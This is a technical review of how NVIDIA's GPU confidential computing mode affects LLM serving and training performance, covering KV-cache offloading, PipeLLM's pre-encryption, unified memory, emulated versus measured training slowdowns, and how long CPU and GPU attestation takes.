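Loading adds little overhead for a server that runs all day, since even the full 287 seconds is only 0.33% of a day. Loading time matters more to a provider that starts servers in response to demand or has to replace a failed one quickly.

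### Spilling and restoring the cache

A language model stores intermediate results for every token it processes so that it doesn't have to compute them again. These results form the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users. When GPU memory runs short, a serving engine can move part of the cache to CPU memory and bring it back later.

Current serving systems move the KV cache out of GPU memory much more often than they swap whole models. *Unified KV Pooling to Accelerate Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) describes modern systems as moving part of the cache through CPU memory to solid-state drives when long contexts outgrow the GPU. Chat and document services have particular reason to do this because a user may return with another question about the same text. None of these studies reports what share of requests require restoring a saved cache, which a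 short question in a new chat does not.

Yin and Wang measured cache restores on a B300 with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. Each request restored 1.1 GiB. Confidential mode raised the time to first token by 131%, from 405 to 935 ms. On the slower RTX Pro 6000, the increase was 43%.

Lower bandwidth explains only part of the B300 result. Copying 1.1 GiB in one context should take about 105 ms in confidential mode and 21 ms without it, a difference of 84 ms, but the measured delay was 530 ms. Yin and Wang attribute the loss to competition between the large restores and the scheduler's small transfers, which share the same secure channel. Turning off overlap scheduling, which also helped decode, cut the time to 413 ms.

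That is only 2% above the ordinary server's 405 ms, but the ordinary server still had overlap on. If encrypted copying alone adds about 84 ms, the ordinary server might well have been faster than 405 ms with overlap off. The flag clearly removes most of the delay, but the true remaining slowdown is probably more than 2%.

A more selective spill policy also helped. By default, vLLM copied gigabytes of cache to the CPU and brought back only megabytes. Yin and Wang changed it to save a block only after it had appeared at least twice, which cut the spilled data from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB. On the Pro 6000, time to first token in confidential mode fell from 1,615 to 544 ms. If this is the same workload whose delay had risen by 43%, the ordinary server took about 1,130 ms with the default policy. The default policy was therefore probably wasteful in both modes, and an ordinary server would benefit from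 the change too.

Restoring a KV cache from host memory can still be worthwhile when confidential mode slows the copy. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives the example of asking Llama 3.1 405B a 32-token question about a 65,000-token document. Without confidential mode, restoring the document's 33 GB cache over PCIe takes about 500 ms, and computing the 32 new tokens takes 13 ms. At the roughly 10 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured in confidential mode, the restore would take 3.3 seconds. Processing the whole document again at the example's computing speed would take much longer, about 26 seconds.

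Another GPU's spare memory may be a better place for the cache than host memory. *Harvest* (2026) tested this without confidential mode and found that Kimi K2's cache reloaded 5.4 to 5.7 times as fast from a neighboring GPU as from host memory. The advantage should be several times larger in confidential mode on Blackwell, because NVLink keeps almost 90% of its bandwidth while a single context's link to the CPU keeps about 20%. Both GPUs would have to belong to the same confidential virtual machine.

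### Models larger than GPU memory

Some software runs models that don't fit on the GPU by keeping part of the weights in CPU memory and fetching each layer as it is needed. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested one such system, FlexGen, on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. Confidential mode reduced throughput by up to 88.2% for OPT-66B, whose weights take up 132 GB. The loss was at least 82.8% in every FlexGen test, including those with a compressed version of OPT-175B.

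The 88.2% loss almost exactly matches the loss expected from slower copying. At least 52 GB of OPT-66B's weights must cross the link on every pass through the model. FlexGen copied at about 56 GB/s without confidential mode and 6 GB/s with it, so the copying alone would take 0.9 and 8.7 seconds respectively, which implies a loss of 89%. Newer systems copy at about 10 GB/s in confidential mode, which would still mean a loss of around 80%.

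Few commercial services are likely to run a model this way. FlexGen is designed for high throughput rather than quick answers, and even without encryption the GPU has to wait for weights to load. Operators can usually avoid the problem by compressing the model or splitting it across GPUs. A single B300 has more than twice the memory needed for OPT-66B's weights.

Tan and colleagues also tested vLLM with OPT-30B, which fits on the H100 but leaves only about 20 GB for everything else. When memory ran out, vLLM paused some requests and moved their caches to CPU memory. With confidential computing on, performance fell by 33 to 53%. The paper calls the 53% figure a throughput drop in one place and a latency overhead in another. The test measured latency at rising request rates, so the figure is probably the drop in the load the server could handle. At low request rates nothing needed swapping,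 and performance was about the same with confidential computing on or off. The smaller OPT-13B lost 15 to 24% with one set of prompts and less than 8% with another.

### Encrypting before the GPU asks

An ordinary confidential copy encrypts the data only when the program requests the transfer, and the GPU may sit idle in the meantime. PipeLLM, the system that Tan and colleagues built, encrypts the data in advance. The difficulty is that each message's encryption depends on its number in the running count that the CPU and GPU share. To encrypt early, the software has to guess both which data the GPU will need and how many messages will come before it. The process works as follows:

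1. PipeLLM watches the program's copies and picks out weights and cache by their size. These transfers usually exceed 128 KB, while others are mostly under 8 KB.
2. It predicts the next transfer from the pattern so far. FlexGen fetches layers in the same order on every pass, and vLLM usually brings back the most recently paused request first.
3. Spare CPU threads encrypt the predicted data, using a message number slightly ahead of the current one to leave room for small transfers in between. The result stays in the virtual machine's private memory.
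4. PipeLLM blocks changes to the original data. If the program tries to alter it, the processor raises a page fault, and PipeLLM knows that the encrypted copy is out of date.
5. When the program requests a transfer, PipeLLM checks that the address, length and message number match. If the number is still ahead of the count, it can send other waiting data first or send one-byte dummy messages until the count catches up. If the count has already passed that number, it must encrypt the data again.

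Data returning from the GPU also gets deferred treatment: PipeLLM lets the program continue and decrypts in the background.

PipeLLM reduced FlexGen's worst-case throughput loss from about 88% to less than 19.6%. For vLLM with OPT-30B, the loss fell to between 5% and 14%. Tan and colleagues attribute much of the remaining loss to the link itself, which carried at most about 40 GB/s in confidential mode even without the delay of CPU encryption.

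The method doesn't depend heavily on accurate predictions. When Tan and colleagues deliberately made every prediction of the order wrong, performance fell by only 8.3%, because most of the encrypted data was still usable later. The method requires spare CPU threads, and its dummy messages could reveal to the host when a model is swapping. Resending one encrypted copy would avoid most of the work, but it would let an attacker recognize repeated data or replay an old message.

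### Unified virtual memory

The largest slowdowns occur with unified virtual memory, which gives the CPU and GPU a single set of addresses so that a program doesn't have to copy data between them itself. When the GPU accesses a page in CPU memory, it raises a page fault, and the driver moves the page to GPU memory. *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs* (2025) notes that this can slow programs significantly even without encryption.

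Yang and colleagues measured kernel running times on an H100 against a baseline with neither unified memory nor confidential mode. Kernels took 5.29 times as long on average with unified memory alone, and 188.87 times as long with confidential mode as well. With both, individual programs ranged from 1.08 to about 164,000 times the baseline. The averages must be geometric, since the highest value alone would push an arithmetic average of fewer than 30 programs above 5,000. The ratio of the two averages shows that confidential mode made unified-memory kernels take about 36 times as long.

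Even that figure would overstate the slowdown of a whole program. An ordinary program copies its data before the kernel starts, so the kernel's running time excludes the copy. With unified memory, the data moves while the kernel runs, so its running time includes the transfer. A kernel that normally finishes in microseconds can appear thousands of times slower just because it has to wait for its data.

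Yang and Jog (2026), in *LÆGIS*, traced the delay to NVIDIA's driver, which encrypts each 4 KB page separately on a single thread, at about 1.3 GB/s. Updating OpenSSL on their machine raised peak encryption speed for ordinary copies from 3.03 to 8.61 GB/s, but did not speed up encryption for unified memory, because that uses the Linux kernel's encryption code instead. The driver's thread was also idle for 87% of the run on average, waiting for the GPU to report more faults.

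Their proposed remedy, LÆGIS, would use that idle time to encrypt pages in advance. PipeLLM has to predict each message's place in the shared count, whereas LÆGIS would give every 2 MB block of memory its own counter, with matching tables on the CPU and GPU. The CPU could then encrypt pages in any order without wasting work. It would start with pages the GPU had already reported missing, then encrypt others while time remained.

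Yang and Jog tested LÆGIS in a simulator, using timings from a real H100 system. Programs ran 2.22 times as fast on average, close to the 2.36 times they would have reached if encryption took no time. When the driver also fetched more neighboring pages at each fault, the speedup rose to 2.74 times. Simply encrypting with four threads made programs 35% slower, because pages are too small to divide efficiently. The design needs changes to how the GPU decrypts data, so operators cannot install it on current chips.

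These gains are small compared with the 36-fold slowdown on the H100. Either most of that slowdown comes from parts of fault handling other than encryption, or the simulated programs are affected much less than the real ones were.

The simplest remedy for language-model serving is to avoid unified memory. FlexGen and vLLM already request their large copies explicitly, and most of the programs in both unified-memory studies were scientific, graph or general computing benchmarks. The extreme figures show a risk for developers who use unified memory to fit more data than the GPU can hold, but they are a poor guide to the overhead of running a typical chatbot.

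## Training: emulated encryption against real hardware

The largest slowdowns reported for confidential training come from an academic study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025). With encryption between the GPUs, training iterations on four H100s took 8.68 times as long on average. For GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, they took 41.6 times as long. In 2026, two companies timed training on real confidential servers with eight GPUs and found that steps took 11 to 48% longer.

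Each training step, or iteration, begins with a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions for a batch of examples. The backward pass then computes gradients, which indicate how each weight should change, and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In data parallelism, each GPU processes different examples, so the GPUs must average their gradients before they update the weights.

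PyTorch, which Lee and colleagues used, does this averaging one group of layers at a time. It launches an all-reduce as soon as a group's gradients are ready, while the GPUs compute the next group's. Without confidential mode, this overlap hides nearly all the communication time. GPT-2-XL's all-reduces took at most 2.6% as long as its backward pass.

### Encryption in software

NVIDIA had described a confidential mode for Hopper that encrypted traffic between GPUs, but it had not released a driver for training on several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. Lee and colleagues therefore added their own encryption wherever data would leave a chip, using OpenSSL on the CPU and custom CUDA kernels on the GPUs.

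The researchers checked the emulation against real confidential computing on a single H100. With only one GPU, the check covered transfers between the GPU and the CPU but not the exchange of gradients between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown in the language models. With two GPUs, confidential computing took up more than 93% of the running time of both GPT-2 models.

Software encryption is a poor substitute for dedicated circuits because the custom kernels share the GPU's cores with training. AES-GCM's authentication tag is also awkward to compute on a GPU, since each block depends on the one before. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by splitting each message into chunks and computing the chunks' tags in parallel, but they still timed their own code rather than NVIDIA's.

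### Counting the cryptographic operations

Their explanation for the slowdown begins with a count of encryptions and decryptions. In a ring all-reduce among *n* GPUs, each GPU divides its gradients into *n* chunks. Adding up the chunks takes *n* − 1 steps, and distributing the sums takes another *n* − 1. In every step, a GPU encrypts the chunk it sends and decrypts the one it receives. That makes two operations in each of 2(*n* − 1) steps, or 4(*n* − 1) per all-reduce. If an iteration has *k* all-reduces, each GPU performs

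4*k*(*n* − 1)

cryptographic operations. Larger models have more gradients and so need more all-reduces.

| Model | All-reduces per iteration | Operations, 2 GPUs | Operations, 4 GPUs | Operations, 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE (a graph network) | 2 | 8 | 24 | 56 |
| ResNet-50 (an image classifier) | 5 | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| BERT-Large (a text model) | 38 | 152 | 456 | 1,064 |
| GPT-2-XL | 142 | 568 | 1,704 | 3,976 |

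The measured slowdowns broadly follow this count. GraphSAGE took 1.85 times as long on four GPUs. On eight GPUs, GPT-2-XL took 81.8 times as long, and the average across models was 11.7 times. The match is imperfect, since GPT-2-Large, a smaller model than GPT-2-XL, took 42.4 times as long on four GPUs.

The count is of messages rather than bytes. Going from two GPUs to four triples the number of operations but halves the size of each chunk, so the data each GPU must encrypt grows by only 50%. With eight GPUs, there are seven times as many operations as with two, but only 1.75 times as much data per GPU. In confidential mode, the GPT-2 models' iterations took 2.9 times as long on four GPUs as on two, and 6.6 times as long on eight. The running time therefore rose almost in proportion to the number of operations and barely depended on how much data each one handled.

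Real hardware also has a fixed delay per exchange, but it is far too small to produce a 41.6-fold slowdown. GPT-2-XL's 142 all-reduces on four GPUs involve 852 ring steps. At 15 µs each, the top of the range Verma and Drean measured on the B300, the delays add up to 13 ms. The model's gradients take about 6 GB at four bytes each. At the all-reduce speeds Asad and Grunseid measured on four B200s, the lost bandwidth would add another 6 ms.

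The 19 ms total is pessimistic because it assumes that none of the delay overlaps with computation. The fastest ordinary iteration that Lee and colleagues recorded on two GPUs, for any model, took 20 ms, so adding 19 ms would at most about double an iteration's time. For 19 ms to cause a 41.6-fold slowdown, the ordinary iteration would have to take less than half a millisecond, which is impossible for a model of this size.

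The small batch size made the GPT-2 results worse. Each GPU held a full copy of the model and had room to process only one example per iteration, compared with 128 for BERT. The volume of gradients depends on the size of the model, not the number of examples, so the GPT-2 runs did a lot of communication relative to their computation. Processing several batches before each exchange could reduce the problem. With eight batches per exchange, the same emulated overhead would make training about 6 times slower instead of 41.6 times.

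### Larger buckets and sharded training

PyTorch collects gradients into buckets and launches one all-reduce per bucket, so users can lower *k* by making the buckets larger. However, each all-reduce then starts later, leaving less of the backward pass to overlap with it. With a single bucket for the whole model, a GPU in a group of four would perform 12 cryptographic operations, but the exchange could not begin until the backward pass had ended.

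Lee and colleagues found that four-GPU training with the best bucket size took 3.03 times as long as training without encryption. The GPUs encrypted the same gradients as before, but in fewer pieces. Changing only the bucket size removed most of the average slowdown, but throughput was still 67% lower than without encryption.

Lee and colleagues also tried sharded training on two GPUs, where each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the rest from the other when needed. The overhead was 21%, whereas ordinary data parallelism on two GPUs had made iterations 1.61 to 16.78 times as long. The 21% result is close to later measurements on real servers, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since the encryption was emulated.

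These figures come from emulation and don't describe any product that NVIDIA sells. Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU mode that NVIDIA released for Hopper, leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. Lee and colleagues object that this mode trusts the links and switches between GPUs, while they trust only the chip packages. They also consider it inflexible, because many research clusters use fewer than eight GPUs at a time. Both objections are reasonable, but they concern security and convenience and don't make the emulated timings a better estimate of the mode's speed.

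Blackwell is closer to the design Lee and colleagues had in mind, but its encrypted links keep almost 90% of their bandwidth on large transfers. The emulation shows that many small exchanges are worse for performance than a few large ones, which also applies to real GPUs, but its slowdown multiples are not a reliable guide to how much confidential computing slows training.

### Timings from real confidential machines

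Three teams have timed training with NVIDIA's own confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid report step times, while Verma and Drean report throughput losses, as do Tan and colleagues. The table converts each result to the other measure and lists both.

| Training run | Hardware | Longer step | Throughput loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43B mixture of experts | 8 B200s | 11% | 10% | Asad and Grunseid |
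| 41B dense model, bf16 | 8 B200s | 13% | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 41B dense model, FP8 | 8 B200s | 24% | 19% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 8 H200s | 22% | 18% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 8 B300s | 27% | 21% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300s | 42% | 30% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200s | 48% | 32% | Verma and Drean |
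| OPT-13B, LoRA with memory swaps | H100 | 16% | 14% | Tan and colleagues |
| OPT-30B, LoRA with memory swaps | H100 | 57% | 36% | Tan and colleagues |

(bf16 and FP8 store numbers in 16 and 8 bits. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the model's own weights and trains small added matrices called adapters.)

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned both models on a conversation dataset and deliberately chose the largest batch size, so that the GPU ran out of memory and had to swap data with the CPU. Their runs therefore belong with the tests of spilling to host memory. A smaller batch or a GPU with more memory would avoid much of this slowdown.

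The tests on eight GPUs are a better guide to training that stays in GPU memory. Even among these tests, the increase in step time varies more than fourfold.

### Eight B200s and the FP8 result

Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models with Megatron-core, NVIDIA's library for large-scale training. They split the dense model by tensor parallelism and the mixture-of-experts model by expert parallelism. Confidential mode raised the dense model's step time in bf16 from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, and raised the mixture-of-experts model's step time from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds.

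They summarize the training overhead as about 10 to 13%. The range appears to mix two measures, since the lower figure matches the mixture-of-experts model's loss of throughput and the upper figure matches the dense model's increase in step time. It also leaves out the FP8 run, whose step time rose from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds. They label the range as bf16 in one summary table but omit that qualification in their advice on budgeting for confidential training.

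The paper's explanation for the larger performance loss with FP8 doesn't fit its own timings. Asad and Grunseid argue that FP8 shortens the arithmetic but not the exchanges between GPUs, so encrypted communication takes up a larger share of a shorter step. But the FP8 step wasn't shorter, since FP8 was 4% slower than bf16 even without confidential mode. If the two formats exchange the same data, encryption should add the same number of seconds to each, yet confidential mode added 1.85 seconds in bf16 and 3.5 seconds in FP8.

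Something else must account for the additional 1.65 seconds. The run used delayed scaling, which tracks the largest recent values in each part of the model to fit numbers into 8 bits. This requires extra small kernels and can require small exchanges between GPUs, and confidential mode greatly slows both. Launches in an eight-GPU confidential machine take about 27 µs longer than normal, so about 61,000 additional launches per step would explain the gap if the GPUs had to wait for each one. That many launches is conceivable in a 14-second step that works through many small batches, but Asad and Grunseid do not report a count.

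An operator with this setup would choose bf16 in both modes, so the relevant increase is 13%. The result provides little evidence about FP8 training that works well. If a better FP8 setup cut the ordinary step to 10 seconds and confidential mode still added 1.85 seconds, the step would take 18.5% longer.

### Is encrypted traffic the cause?

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training overhead to encrypted communication between GPUs and call it a hardware floor that software cannot lower. Their link measurements make this doubtful even for the bf16 run. All-reduces on four B200s took about 19% longer in confidential mode. At that rate, confidential mode would add 1.85 seconds to a step only if the ordinary step spent about 10 seconds on all-reduces that did not overlap with computation.

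A 13.95-second step probably doesn't have room for that much communication. The paper reports 627 TFLOPS for the dense model. Yin and Wang measured about 1,570 TFLOPS for a large matrix multiplication on a B300. If a B200 can multiply at about the same speed, the arithmetic alone took about 5.6 seconds, leaving 8.4 seconds for everything else. Lost bandwidth could explain much of the increase, but kernel launches and fixed delays per exchange probably contributed too. Losing the switches' ability to add up partial results may also matter more in training than in that link test.

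Verma and Drean's results on the H200 are stronger evidence against encryption as the only cause. Full fine-tuning of Gemma took 22% longer per step and LoRA took 48% longer. Hopper sends NVLink traffic in plaintext, so encryption between GPUs cannot have caused any of that increase. Hopper launches kernels more slowly in confidential mode and has nearly the same fixed delay per exchange as Blackwell. Verma and Drean also turned on the CPU's memory encryption, which could slow the preparation of each step.

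### Why adapter training loses more

LoRA lost more throughput than full fine-tuning on both generations of GPU. If exchanging gradients were the main problem, as in the emulation, LoRA should have lost less, because it changes few weights and so has little gradient data to exchange.

Verma and Drean explain that a LoRA step does less arithmetic but needs much of the same coordination, so the overhead becomes a larger share of the step. This is the *k*/*c* relation with a smaller *c*. As a rough check, if confidential mode adds the same number of seconds to both kinds of step, the ordinary LoRA step would have to take 63% as long as a full fine-tuning step for Llama (26.6 divided by 42.2) and 46% as long for Gemma (22.0 divided by 47.7).

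A LoRA step should take about two-thirds as long as a full fine-tuning step. Full fine-tuning spends roughly one part of its work on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. LoRA can skip one of the two backward parts, the computation of gradients for the model's own weights, because those weights are frozen. The Llama results fit this estimate well. For Gemma, either the LoRA step saves more time elsewhere, perhaps in updating the weights and exchanging gradients, or confidential mode added more seconds to it than to the full step. Verma and Drean publish only ratios for training, so their results can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

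LoRA has a larger percentage loss than full fine-tuning in confidential mode, but each step would still finish sooner if LoRA steps are shorter to begin with and confidential mode adds the same time to both. On that assumption, if an ordinary full fine-tuning step for Llama takes one unit of time, the same step would take 1.27 units in confidential mode and a LoRA step would take about 0.90.

### What separates the two companies' results

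Asad and Grunseid's bf16 steps took 11 to 13% longer, compared with 22 to 48% for Verma and Drean. The chips are unlikely to explain the gap, since the B200 and B300 belong to the same generation and the H200 losses are similar to those on the B300. The amount of communication doesn't seem to explain it either. Asad and Grunseid's dense model used tensor parallelism, which requires communication in every layer, yet it lost less throughput than any of Verma and Drean's runs.

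The training software is a more likely reason. Verma and Drean used NeMo AutoModel, an NVIDIA framework, with Transformers, a general-purpose library of models. Megatron-core and its companion library TransformerEngine are built for large training runs and combine many small operations into fewer kernels. Confidential mode can delay the GPU more often when a framework launches more kernels. No one has run the same model in both frameworks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

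The amount of work in each step probably matters too, because a fixed delay is a smaller share of a longer step. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, by a common rule of thumb. If the reported 627 TFLOPS is the rate for each GPU, Asad and Grunseid's dense model processed about 280,000 tokens per step. Verma and Drean used ready-made fine-tuning recipes, and the one for Llama used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. Unless that recipe packed many examples into each batch, its steps would have contained far less work.

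Better software might reduce both companies' performance losses. NVIDIA's published adaptations are for inference engines, and its own B300 benchmark covered only inference. The most effective of those adaptations, the worker-thread readback, would not carry over directly because a training step doesn't wait for a sampled token. Recording more of each step in CUDA graphs could help if kernel launches are the main cause of the losses. Neither company reports trying this for training, so it is too early to treat the present losses as the minimum.

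The results also have little statistical support. Verma and Drean made one run per mode and took the median throughput over 80 to 100 steps after a warm-up. Asad and Grunseid give a single time for each training setup and don't mention repeated runs. The differences between modes are large enough that confidential mode almost certainly slowed training, but a gap of one or two percentage points, such as the one between the dense and mixture-of-experts models in bf16, could be noise.

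### Input data, checkpoints and scale

Most training traffic passes between GPUs, but each batch must also come from the CPU. For text, this transfer is small. In the emulated GPT-2 runs, each GPU exchanged gradients more than 3,000 times as large as the input. Images are much larger, and encrypting batches of 1,024 images on the CPU took 8.6% of ResNet-50's running time on two GPUs. That encryption used OpenSSL on an actual CPU, so the figure may be more realistic than those for the emulated traffic between GPUs, although newer software can encrypt faster.

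Long training runs also save checkpoints, copies of the training state from which they can resume after a failure. The published timings of steady training steps exclude these. A typical training setup stores about 14 bytes per parameter in weights and optimizer state, so a 41B model has about 574 GB to save, or 72 GB per GPU on an eight-GPU server. In confidential mode, copying each GPU's share to CPU memory at about 10 GB/s would take about 7 seconds, instead of just over one second normally. One checkpoint an hour would add less than 0.2% to the running time if all eight GPUs could copy at full speed at once.

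These runs all fit in a single server. The largest model has 70 billion parameters, and Verma and Drean fine-tuned it instead of training it from scratch. Frontier pretraining runs for weeks on thousands of GPUs and exchanges gradients over a network between servers, where confidential mode adds further obstacles. A performance loss of 10 to 32% is therefore a reasonable range for current training software on one eight-GPU server, but it cannot be applied directly to a frontier run.

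## How long attestation takes

Attesting one confidential CPU and one GPU together took 1.16 seconds in one published test and 8.3 seconds in another. Either delay would be trivial if attestation ran once a day, but not if it ran once a minute.

### Two end-to-end timings

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) timed 100 attestation checks on an Intel TDX machine with one H200, from the start of the confidential virtual machine's request to the arrival of the verdict. The mean was 1.16 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds.

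The test left out some work a production service would do. The verifier ran on the same host, which removed the network delay between it and the virtual machine. Intel's certificates were already in a local cache. The server was a pre-production system whose signature Intel's library could not verify, so the team skipped that check. They also skipped the GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognize. A full check on the same machine would probably take longer.

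ENCLAVEX adds a second check, which verifies the application itself and reportedly took 0.0147 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1508 seconds. Those two numbers can't both be right, because running times are never negative and the standard deviation of 100 non-negative values can be at most 10 times their mean. Here it is 10.3 times. The check may well be fast, since it mostly involves hashing and signing, but these figures don't support the claim that it adds only about 1% to attestation time.

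*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports the slower result. Attesting an AMD SEV-SNP machine with one H100 took 8.3 seconds on average over 100 runs. The researchers used NVIDIA's attestation software and reached their attestation service over an encrypted web connection. They do not break down the 8.3 seconds, but an AMD CPU produces its report in milliseconds, so most of the time probably went to the GPU's report, requests to NVIDIA's servers and the software tools. The gap between the two results may therefore come more from the steps that Schambach and colleagues avoided than from the chips.

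### Timing the parts

A complete check has six parts: the CPU's evidence, the GPU's signed report, certificate and revocation checks, comparison with reference values, network round trips, and the release of keys. Separate timings exist mainly for the CPU:

- De Murtas, D'Elia and colleagues, in *CONFBENCH*, timed the creation and checking of reports on Intel and AMD machines.
- Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, obtained Intel reports 500 times on Google Cloud and 500 times on a local server.
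- *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) measured AMD reports when several threads asked for them at once.
- *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) timed checks on Nitro, Amazon's own isolation system, without a GPU.

| Part | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Creating an AMD report | 4.4 ms | *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* |
| Creating an AMD report | 19 ms | De Murtas and colleagues |
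| Checking an AMD report | 22 ms | De Murtas and colleagues |
| Obtaining an Intel report, Google Cloud | 50 ms | Rezabek and colleagues |
| Creating an Intel report | 162 ms | De Murtas and colleagues |
| Obtaining an Intel report, local server | 1,100 ms | Rezabek and colleagues |
| Checking an Intel report | 1,206 ms | De Murtas and colleagues |
| Checking a Nitro report (95th percentile) | 4.8 ms | *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* |
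| GPU report, GPU certificates, reference values, key release | No separate timing | – |

The cryptography is fast. The Nitro check verified a signed document, its certificate chain and a fresh random number in under 5 ms. Intel's check took over a second, probably because the software downloaded revocation lists and other data from Intel. The AMD check read its certificates from the machine. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) cites an earlier finding that attestation typically takes under 10 ms. That is plausible for an AMD report or a local signature check, but too low for a check that contacts a vendor's servers.

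Obtaining an Intel report took 22 times as long on the local server as on Google Cloud. Rezabek and colleagues suspect caching or another difference in host setup. This variation makes the 1.16 seconds in ENCLAVEX hard to interpret. The GPU added almost nothing if the Intel report took 1.1 seconds there too, but if the report took 0.16 seconds, the GPU and its checks may account for most of the remaining second.

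The time GPU attestation takes also depends on the network, because the verifier has to contact NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues found that the revocation check alone takes several requests, and that each reference file has its own certificate chain and signature to check. These downloads and requests probably take longer than comparing the report's 64 fingerprints with the approved values, which should take almost no time.

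### Several GPUs, local and remote verifiers

All these timings cover at most one GPU. Intel's verification service can check up to eight GPUs in one request, and it returns an overall result and details for each GPU. Every GPU has its own key and report, so some of the work must increase with the number of GPUs. Eight checks in a row at 1.16 seconds each would take 9.3 seconds. A batch request should take less, since it needs only one CPU report and GPUs with the same driver and firmware could share the reference files.

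Verifying locally doesn't necessarily save time, because the local verifier in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still relies on NVIDIA's online services. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* describes the remote option, in which a local program collects the evidence and NVIDIA's attestation service verifies it, so the customer's machine may need fewer network requests. A cache near the GPUs could save more time than either option. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes one for large or isolated sites, available under a separate agreement. None of the timing studies compares these options.

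### Starting a confidential machine

Attestation is only part of the startup time. In tests by Bodea and colleagues, a confidential virtual machine for one software agent took about 18 seconds to boot, compared with 6.5 seconds for an ordinary one. The extra 11.6 seconds is more time than their platform attestation took.

On a shared B300 server, the host must also activate a partition, the group of GPUs that the switches will connect, before the virtual machine boots. Yin and Wang found that activating or deactivating a partition takes 10 to 20 seconds. Their server offered 15 predefined partitions: one of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two and eight of one. A provider will rarely have to wait for this step unless it regroups GPUs often, such as for every short job.

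Proving which model is running can take longer than proving which hardware it runs on. Bodea and colleagues spent 15.6 seconds attesting the model and 1.6 seconds attesting the agent. To attest a model, the software computes a cryptographic fingerprint of its files. If the model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama from their other tests, which is about 8.5 GB, the software processed roughly 0.55 GB per second. At that rate, fingerprinting GPT-OSS-120B would take almost two minutes, while the best confidential loader loads it in 8.4 seconds. An operator can compute the fingerprint once and reuse it, as Bodea and colleagues do, or fingerprint several files in parallel.

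Booting, platform attestation and model attestation add up to about 42 seconds in their tests. Once a day, that is 0.05% of machine time.

### Repeated checks

NVIDIA points out that a check at startup adds no delay to later requests. However, the report describes the machine only at the moment of the check. If NVIDIA revoked a certificate the next day, a service that checks only at startup would not detect it. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using the affected device or software after a revocation. New customers may also want a report that includes their own random number.

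If all work stops for *t* seconds at each check, and a check happens every *T* seconds, the fraction of time lost is *t*/*T*.

| Frequency | Loss at 1.16 s per check | Loss at 8.3 s per check |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.0013% | 0.0096% |
| Hourly | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| Every 10 minutes | 0.19% | 1.4% |
| Every minute | 1.9% | 13.8% |

Even the slower check would take up little time if it ran hourly. The loss of computing time could be smaller still, because the GPU need not stop working during the check. According to Gu and colleagues, the evidence suggests that a dedicated security processor produces the GPU's report, rather than the cores that run the model. The verifier runs on a CPU or on another machine. But the security processor also checks and decrypts some of the commands that start GPU work, so very frequent reports might delay the start of that work. None of the attestation studies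 tested this by running a model at full load while requesting reports at different intervals.

A repeated check also doesn't have to cover everything again. Omega, built by Bodea and colleagues, keeps its earlier measurements of the platform and model, and for each request adds only fingerprints of the user's input and the answer. This gives the user evidence of which system produced that answer, but adds about 0.2 seconds to every request. In another of their tests, a request to GPT-OSS-120B took about 1.67 seconds, so an extra 0.2 seconds would make it about 12% longer.

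The CPU may also limit the rate of such checks. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* found that a virtual machine's requests for AMD reports are queued, so when ten threads requested reports at once, the last received its report after 44 ms. One virtual machine could therefore get at most about 227 reports per second. A service that produced more answers per second than that could not get a separate hardware report for each one.

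### What a valid report leaves unproved

More frequent checks make the evidence fresher but don't extend what it covers. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that a report normally covers only the software the machine measured at launch. Two programs that start later in separate containers on the same machine get identical reports. A verifier needs further evidence to identify which program is requesting a key.

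On a shared B300 server, the reports also don't cover the host program that configures the switches, or the routing tables that determine where NVLink traffic can go. Yin and Wang ran two confidential machines with four GPUs each on one server, and both passed GPU attestation. A customer can verify the CPU's evidence, each GPU's report and mode, and the apparent health of the links. Encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable, but the customer must still trust the operator's account of how the GPUs are connected. Yin and Wang suggest running the host program in its own attested virtual machine and having it sign the routing tables. Confidential machines with a single GPU don't have this problem.

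A report doesn't prove where the machine is, either. Rezabek and colleagues describe relay attacks, in which an operator passes off a valid report from one machine as evidence about another. Location matters because someone with physical access can attack the hardware. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker with a stolen key could sign false reports that appear genuine.

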